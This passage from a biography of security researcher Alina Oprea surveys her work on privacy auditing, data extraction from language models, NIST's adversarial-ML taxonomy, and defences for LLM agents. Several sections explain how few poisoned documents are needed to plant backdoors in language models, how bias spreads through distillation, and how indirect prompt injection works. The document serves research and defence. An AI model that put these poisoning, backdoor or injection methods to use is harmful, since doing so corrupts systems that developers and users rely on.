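Existing poisoning attacks worked badly here because they rely on points that change the model a lot, and clipping removes most of that effect. Jagielski and colleagues instead chose poison points that shift the model in the direction in which the honest data varies least, where even a small shift is noticeable.

On a data set of shopping records, where ε was proven to be at most 4, their audit showed that it was at least 0.46. An earlier privacy attack could show only that it was at least 0.04. Across their tests, the proven limit was usually about ten times the audit's result. Better proofs had already made the limit more than a thousand times lower than the simplest analysis did, so the audit showed that another improvement of that size was impossible for these settings.

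The audit also found that the measured value depended on how training started, which the proofs ignored. In one set of tests, all with a proven limit of 4, the measured value was 0.75 when every model started from the same initial state and 0.20 when the starting point was random, as is usual. A low value is weak evidence of safety, however, because a better attack might produce a higher one. Jagielski and colleagues compare auditing to the way code-breakers test ciphers, and do not think it can replace proofs.

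Later audits closed most of the gap:

- *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) introduced a method that needs far fewer training runs and can check whether software implements DP-SGD correctly.
- Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, measured about 7 against a proven limit of 10 on samples of 1,000 records, by choosing the model's starting point to suit the audit.
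- *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) used audits to test four published training methods against the guarantees claimed for them.

Oprea also took part in this later work, with papers in 2023 and 2024 on making audits more efficient. DP-SGD now looks unlikely to be much more private than its proofs guarantee, at least against strong attackers. However, in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter that removes suspicious examples during training without weakening the proven guarantee. Existing audits that plant a record in the training data then measured an ε close to zero. Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered models leak less or these audits miss some of the leakage.

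### Getting training data out of GPT-2

An audit measures leakage as a number, whereas *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) recovered leaked text from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages shared on Reddit. The team had the model generate text, picked out passages that it seemed to have memorised, and checked them against the training data, confirming about 600 sequences.

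Oprea was one of twelve authors. According to the paper's list of contributions, she helped write and edit it and, with Úlfar Erlingsson and Dawn Song, advised on the security goals. Others proposed the research question and wrote the code. Jagielski had a larger part, working on the definition of memorisation and reviewing the extracted text by hand. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021.

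Later attacks extracted far more than six hundred sequences. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports extracting more than 590,000 different memorised sequences from one open model with 6 billion parameters, and over 30 million after generating 500 times as much text. *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026) describes extracting two whole novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

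The standard for proving memorisation has also risen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that an exact match with the training data is not proof alone, because a capable model can also reproduce text it never saw in training, for instance by copying from the prompt. The paper proposes first measuring how often the model reproduces comparable unseen text. This objection is strongest for short or predictable passages, since it is hard to see how a model could produce an entire novel by guessing.

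### Students, postdocs and a Google award

Jagielski was the first of five students to finish a doctorate with Oprea:

| Graduate | PhD | Co-adviser | First post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Jagielski | 2021 | Cristina Nita-Rotaru | Google Research |
| Talha Ongun | 2023 | none listed | CrowdStrike |
| Giorgio Severi | 2024 | none listed | Microsoft |
| Alesia Chernikova | 2024 | none listed | Network Science Institute, Northeastern |
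| Lisa Oakley | 2025 | none listed | Proof Trading |

Much of the group's work lay outside poisoning. Ongun worked mainly on detecting malware and other threats, and Oakley on FlipIt and on mathematical checks of security and privacy. Chernikova studied how malware spreads, as well as evasion attacks on trained models. A 2019 paper she wrote with Oprea tested such attacks on neural networks for self-driving cars.

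Oprea has also supervised two postdoctoral researchers, Afsah Anwar (2021 to 2022) and Anshuman Suri (2024 to 2026). She lists seven current doctoral students. Harsh Chaudhari and John Abascal, who both started in 2021, have been with her longest.

In 2019 Google announced the 2018 winners of its Security and Privacy research awards, chosen by a committee of its senior researchers. Oprea was one of seven winners, and Google gave their universities more than half a million dollars in total. Google's *Working with security researchers to make the web safer for everyone* lists her under "Cloud Security" and gives no other reason for choosing her. The label fits her years at RSA better than the work on poisoning, which was just getting started.

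## Standards work, language models and her current role

In 2022 Oprea wrote a six-page article for the magazine *Computer* with Anoop Singhal and Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. "Poisoning Attacks Against Machine Learning: Can Machine Learning Be Trustworthy?" discusses the danger of poisoned training data and the difficulty of defending against it. Oprea and Vassilev then worked on a common terminology for the whole field of adversarial machine learning.

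### A shared vocabulary for attacks

Specialists in machine learning and in cybersecurity often use different words for the same attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Oprea and Vassilev (2023) proposed standard terms and a taxonomy for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. NIST took public comments on the draft from March to September 2023.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published the finished version of *Adversarial Machine Learning* in January 2024. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Robust Intelligence had joined as authors. The main change was to separate predictive AI, which sorts things into categories or estimates numbers, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

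Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published an update, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. Its two new authors were Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute. All three versions are voluntary guidance and set no legal standard.

The taxonomy classifies an attack by five questions. The right-hand column applies them to the 2020 attack by Oprea's group that made a model fail on one group of people or images:

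| Question | Possible answers | Attack on one group |
|---|---|---|
| What type of system is it? | Predictive or generative | Predictive |
| When does the attack happen? | During training or after deployment | During training |
| What is the goal? | To make the system useless, to make it give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing, or to learn private information | Wrong answers |
| What can the attacker do? | For example, change training data, inputs, source code or the model itself, or only send queries | Add mislabelled training data |
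| What does the attacker know? | Everything (white-box), almost nothing (black-box) or something in between (gray-box) | Gray-box: has similar data, but not the victim's data or model |

The taxonomy groups attacks that have the same goal, even if their techniques are very different. For instance, an attacker can make a predictive model useless by poisoning its training data or by sending it inputs that take an unusual amount of energy and time to process.

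The 2025 version changed the fourth goal, which applies to generative AI. In 2024 it was "abuse", which NIST explained as planting false information in a source, such as a web page, that an AI system then absorbs. In 2025 it became "misuse", which means trying to get around the restrictions developers place on a model's output. Developers had been adding more of these restrictions as models became more capable, which gave attackers a new target.

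The 2025 version also separates attacks on language models by the route they take:

- In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with the data or the ready-made model that a developer builds on.
- In a direct prompting attack, the attacker types the harmful request into the system.
- In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the system will read while working for somebody else.

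An indirect prompt injection may put a system out of service, falsify its answers or leak a user's data. The risk grows when a language model can also act through tools, websites or other software, and the 2025 version has a new section on the security of these AI agents.

### Defences without proofs

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the available defences guarantee little. Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proof of security, and some researchers have proved limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers mostly adopt a defence because it seems to work, so a new attack may defeat it, as happened with TRIM, the 2018 defence for regression models.

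They contrast this with modern cryptography, which they say often relies on information-theoretically secure algorithms. That overstates the security of most everyday encryption, which is safe only as long as certain problems are too hard to compute. Information-theoretic security means that an attacker fails even with unlimited computing power. The proofs in Oprea's thesis had to allow for the chance of someone breaking the cipher or the hash. But a cryptographer can often show that a large system is secure if a few well-studied components are, and nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network.

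Differential privacy is the main exception, but its proof covers only attacks on individual training records. It does not stop an attacker from copying the model, and it has not worked well in tests against attackers trying to learn properties of the whole dataset, such as the share of people with a certain illness.

Even where the proof applies, it may guarantee little privacy. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, far above 8, which already guarantees hardly any protection. The real protection may be much better, but the proof can't establish that. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend privacy auditing alongside the mathematical analysis, and credit the idea to the 2020 paper by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea.

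### "Fairly easy to mount"

In its January 4, 2024 announcement, NIST quoted Oprea as saying that most of these attacks are "fairly easy to mount" and require little knowledge of the system. She added that an attacker could carry out a poisoning attack by "controlling a few dozen training samples", a very small percentage of the training set. Vassilev said that anyone who claims to have solved the theoretical problems is selling "snake oil".

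Her team's earlier attack on a face data set gives the figure some support, since it needed only 29 poisoned points against one unusually vulnerable group. Language models seemed a harder target because they learn from billions of words. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would control a certain percentage of the training data, and for a large model even a tiny percentage is an enormous amount of text.

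Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and included Davies, one of Oprea's co-authors on the taxonomy. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They poisoned some of the training documents to plant a backdoor in each model.

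The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly the same for every model. Harvey (2025) reported in *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* that 250 documents were enough for every model size. If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, one who needed 250 documents for 6 billion tokens would have needed almost 11,000 for 260 billion. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a model during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

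The 250 documents are several times "a few dozen", but Oprea was talking about poisoning in general, and they make up a far smaller share of the data than her argument required. The study is limited because its main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that he worried about a trigger that makes a model drop its safety training. Such a trigger would be much more dangerous, and the main experiments did not test it.

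The word "easy" is more doubtful. In the 2025 taxonomy, which Oprea co-wrote, Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world", because the attacker needs some control over the training process. They describe three real cases:

- Users of Twitter corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016, and Microsoft took it down.
- Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
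- Someone submitted many similar samples of a family of ransomware, malware that locks files for payment, to VirusTotal, which led to false classifications.

All three systems kept learning from new material that outsiders could supply. The Gmail attackers also used vastly more than a few dozen samples.

The two statements are compatible if "easy" refers to the number of samples and "difficult" to getting them into the training set. Getting them in may not be very hard when a language model is trained on public web pages, since anyone can publish a page. But an attacker still has to get the pages collected and past the developer's filters, which the October 2025 study did not test. The evidence supports Oprea's claim that an attacker needs few poisoned samples, but it doesn't establish that most attacks are easy in practice.

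She was more cautious about AI as a defence on a panel at Northeastern's campus in Arlington, Virginia, which Cohen reported in *AI Expected to Magnify the Complexity of Cybersecurity Challenges, Experts Say*. The article is undated, but it quotes a sentence from the NIST taxonomy in the wording of the 2025 version. Oprea, who had spent years building AI attack detectors at RSA, called false positives, or false alarms, the "number one challenge" in using AI to detect attacks. At a company with 100,000 computers, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand each day produces 100 false alarms a day. She also warned that an AI component added for defence could become the weakest point in a system.

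### A sabbatical at Google Research

Oprea spent the 2022–23 academic year on sabbatical at Google Research. Her 2020 audit had a practical weakness, which was that it required training hundreds of models. Three papers she wrote with Google colleagues address either this weakness or the privacy of people whose text is used to train language models.

"One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning", by Galen Andrew, Peter Kairouz, Oprea and others, presents a method for estimating privacy that needs only one training run. In federated learning, many participants, often phones, train a model together. Each computes an update from its own data and sends only that update to a central server. Auditing such a model by training it hundreds of times would be impractical.

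Andrew and colleagues add a number of fake participants, called canaries, each of which sends an update pointing in a random direction. A model's parameters can be treated as coordinates in a space with as many dimensions as there are parameters. In such a space two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to zero. For d parameters its typical size is

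1 / √d,

or about 0.001 for a model with a million parameters. The auditor compares each canary's direction with the overall change in the model. If the cosines are clearly higher than chance would produce, the canaries have left a trace, and the auditor can convert the size of that trace into an estimate of ε. Like the 2020 audit, it can miss leakage that a better attack would find. The paper was chosen for an oral presentation at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

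A second paper, by Krishna Pillutla, Andrew, Kairouz, Oprea and two others, improves audits that still require training many models. Pillutla and colleagues draw the canaries at random and test for each one separately, so each trained model provides several measurements and the auditor needs fewer models. Their method avoids the penalty that the 2020 method imposed for planting several points.

The third, "User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models" (2024), is about whether an attacker can tell that a company fine-tuned a model on a particular person's writing. The attacker has some text by that person, but not necessarily the text used in training. People whose writing is unusual, or who contributed a lot of it, are the most exposed. Limiting the amount of text from each person reduces the risk, but also leaves less data for training.

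At this time, Oprea and her Northeastern students were studying how poisoning affects privacy. In papers from 2023 and 2024, she, Harsh Chaudhari and others showed that an attacker who can poison some of the training data learns more about the rest. One of their attacks estimates what fraction of the records has a sensitive property.

### Bias that passes from one model to another

Large language models are expensive to run, so companies often train a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), which Chaudhari, Oprea and four co-authors presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, studies what happens when the teacher has been poisoned.

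"Bias" has a broad meaning here. It covers any slant an attacker might want in the answers, such as advertising a product, steering a story in a certain direction or recommending insecure program code. The attacker adds a few biased examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data and has no access to the student. Chaudhari and colleagues then measured how often each model's answers contained the bias. They tested two versions:

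- In the targeted version, the bias should appear in one kind of task, while the model behaves normally elsewhere.
- In the untargeted version, it should spread to many tasks, including some that the poisoned examples did not cover.

In the targeted version, poisoning 25 examples, or 0.25% of the fine-tuning data, led the teacher to give biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. In the untargeted version, the bias appeared 6 to 29 times as often in students as in the teacher on tasks that were not in the training data. A large ratio can start from a very low rate, so the firmer finding is that distillation did not remove the bias. A company might have hoped it would, since the student never sees the poisoned examples.

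A student can learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. Chaudhari and colleagues found more bias in students trained on the probabilities, presumably because these carry more information about the teacher, including its bias.

Existing defences, such as filters for unusual text and language models used as judges, often missed the biased examples. A fluent answer that recommends a certain brand does not look suspicious by itself. The result also fits Oprea's remark about "a few dozen" samples better than the study of 250 documents does, though fine-tuning data is usually much smaller and more closely controlled than the web text used to train a model from scratch.

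### Leaderboards and AI agents

Developers often choose models from leaderboards, which publicly rank models by performance. In a paper presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Oprea and colleagues at Northeastern and elsewhere examined how attackers could exploit developers' trust in these rankings to distribute malicious models widely.

Her recent work also includes defences for systems built around language models. ACE, presented in 2026, is for systems in which a language model uses outside apps. The model makes its plan from trusted information before it deals with the apps, and ACE then checks the plan against the user's security rules. SAGA, presented at the same conference, lets users of AI agents decide which other agents may contact theirs, and enforces those decisions with cryptography. Both designs put limits around the language model instead of relying on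 it to recognise every attack, an approach closer to Oprea's early work on untrusted servers than to most of her papers on machine learning.

MUZZLE, a preprint from February 2026, describes a tool that automatically tests web agents for weaknesses to indirect prompt injection. Web agents browse and act on websites for a user. The tool adapts its tests to the agent's behavior, so developers can look for problems that a fixed list of tests would miss.

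### Current posts and recognition

Oprea is now a full professor and Khoury College's assistant dean of faculty affairs. She led the programme committees that selected papers for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2018 and 2019 and for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020 and 2021. She was vice chair of the IEEE symposium in 2025 and general chair in 2026.

Since 2025 she has been an editor of *ACM Transactions on AI Security and Privacy*. The college's profile still lists her as an associate editor of a different ACM journal, *Transactions on Privacy and Security*, but according to her homepage she held that post from 2014 to 2023. Her teaching has shifted from cryptography and security analytics in her first years at Northeastern to "Trustworthy Generative AI" in 2024 and "Machine Learning Security and Privacy" in 2025.

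In 2024 she received the Distinguished Alumni Award from CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute. The award goes to CyLab alumni from any department whose achievements in security or privacy have had an impact, according to the University of Maryland's *Mazurek Honored with 2022 CyLab Distinguished Alumni Award*.
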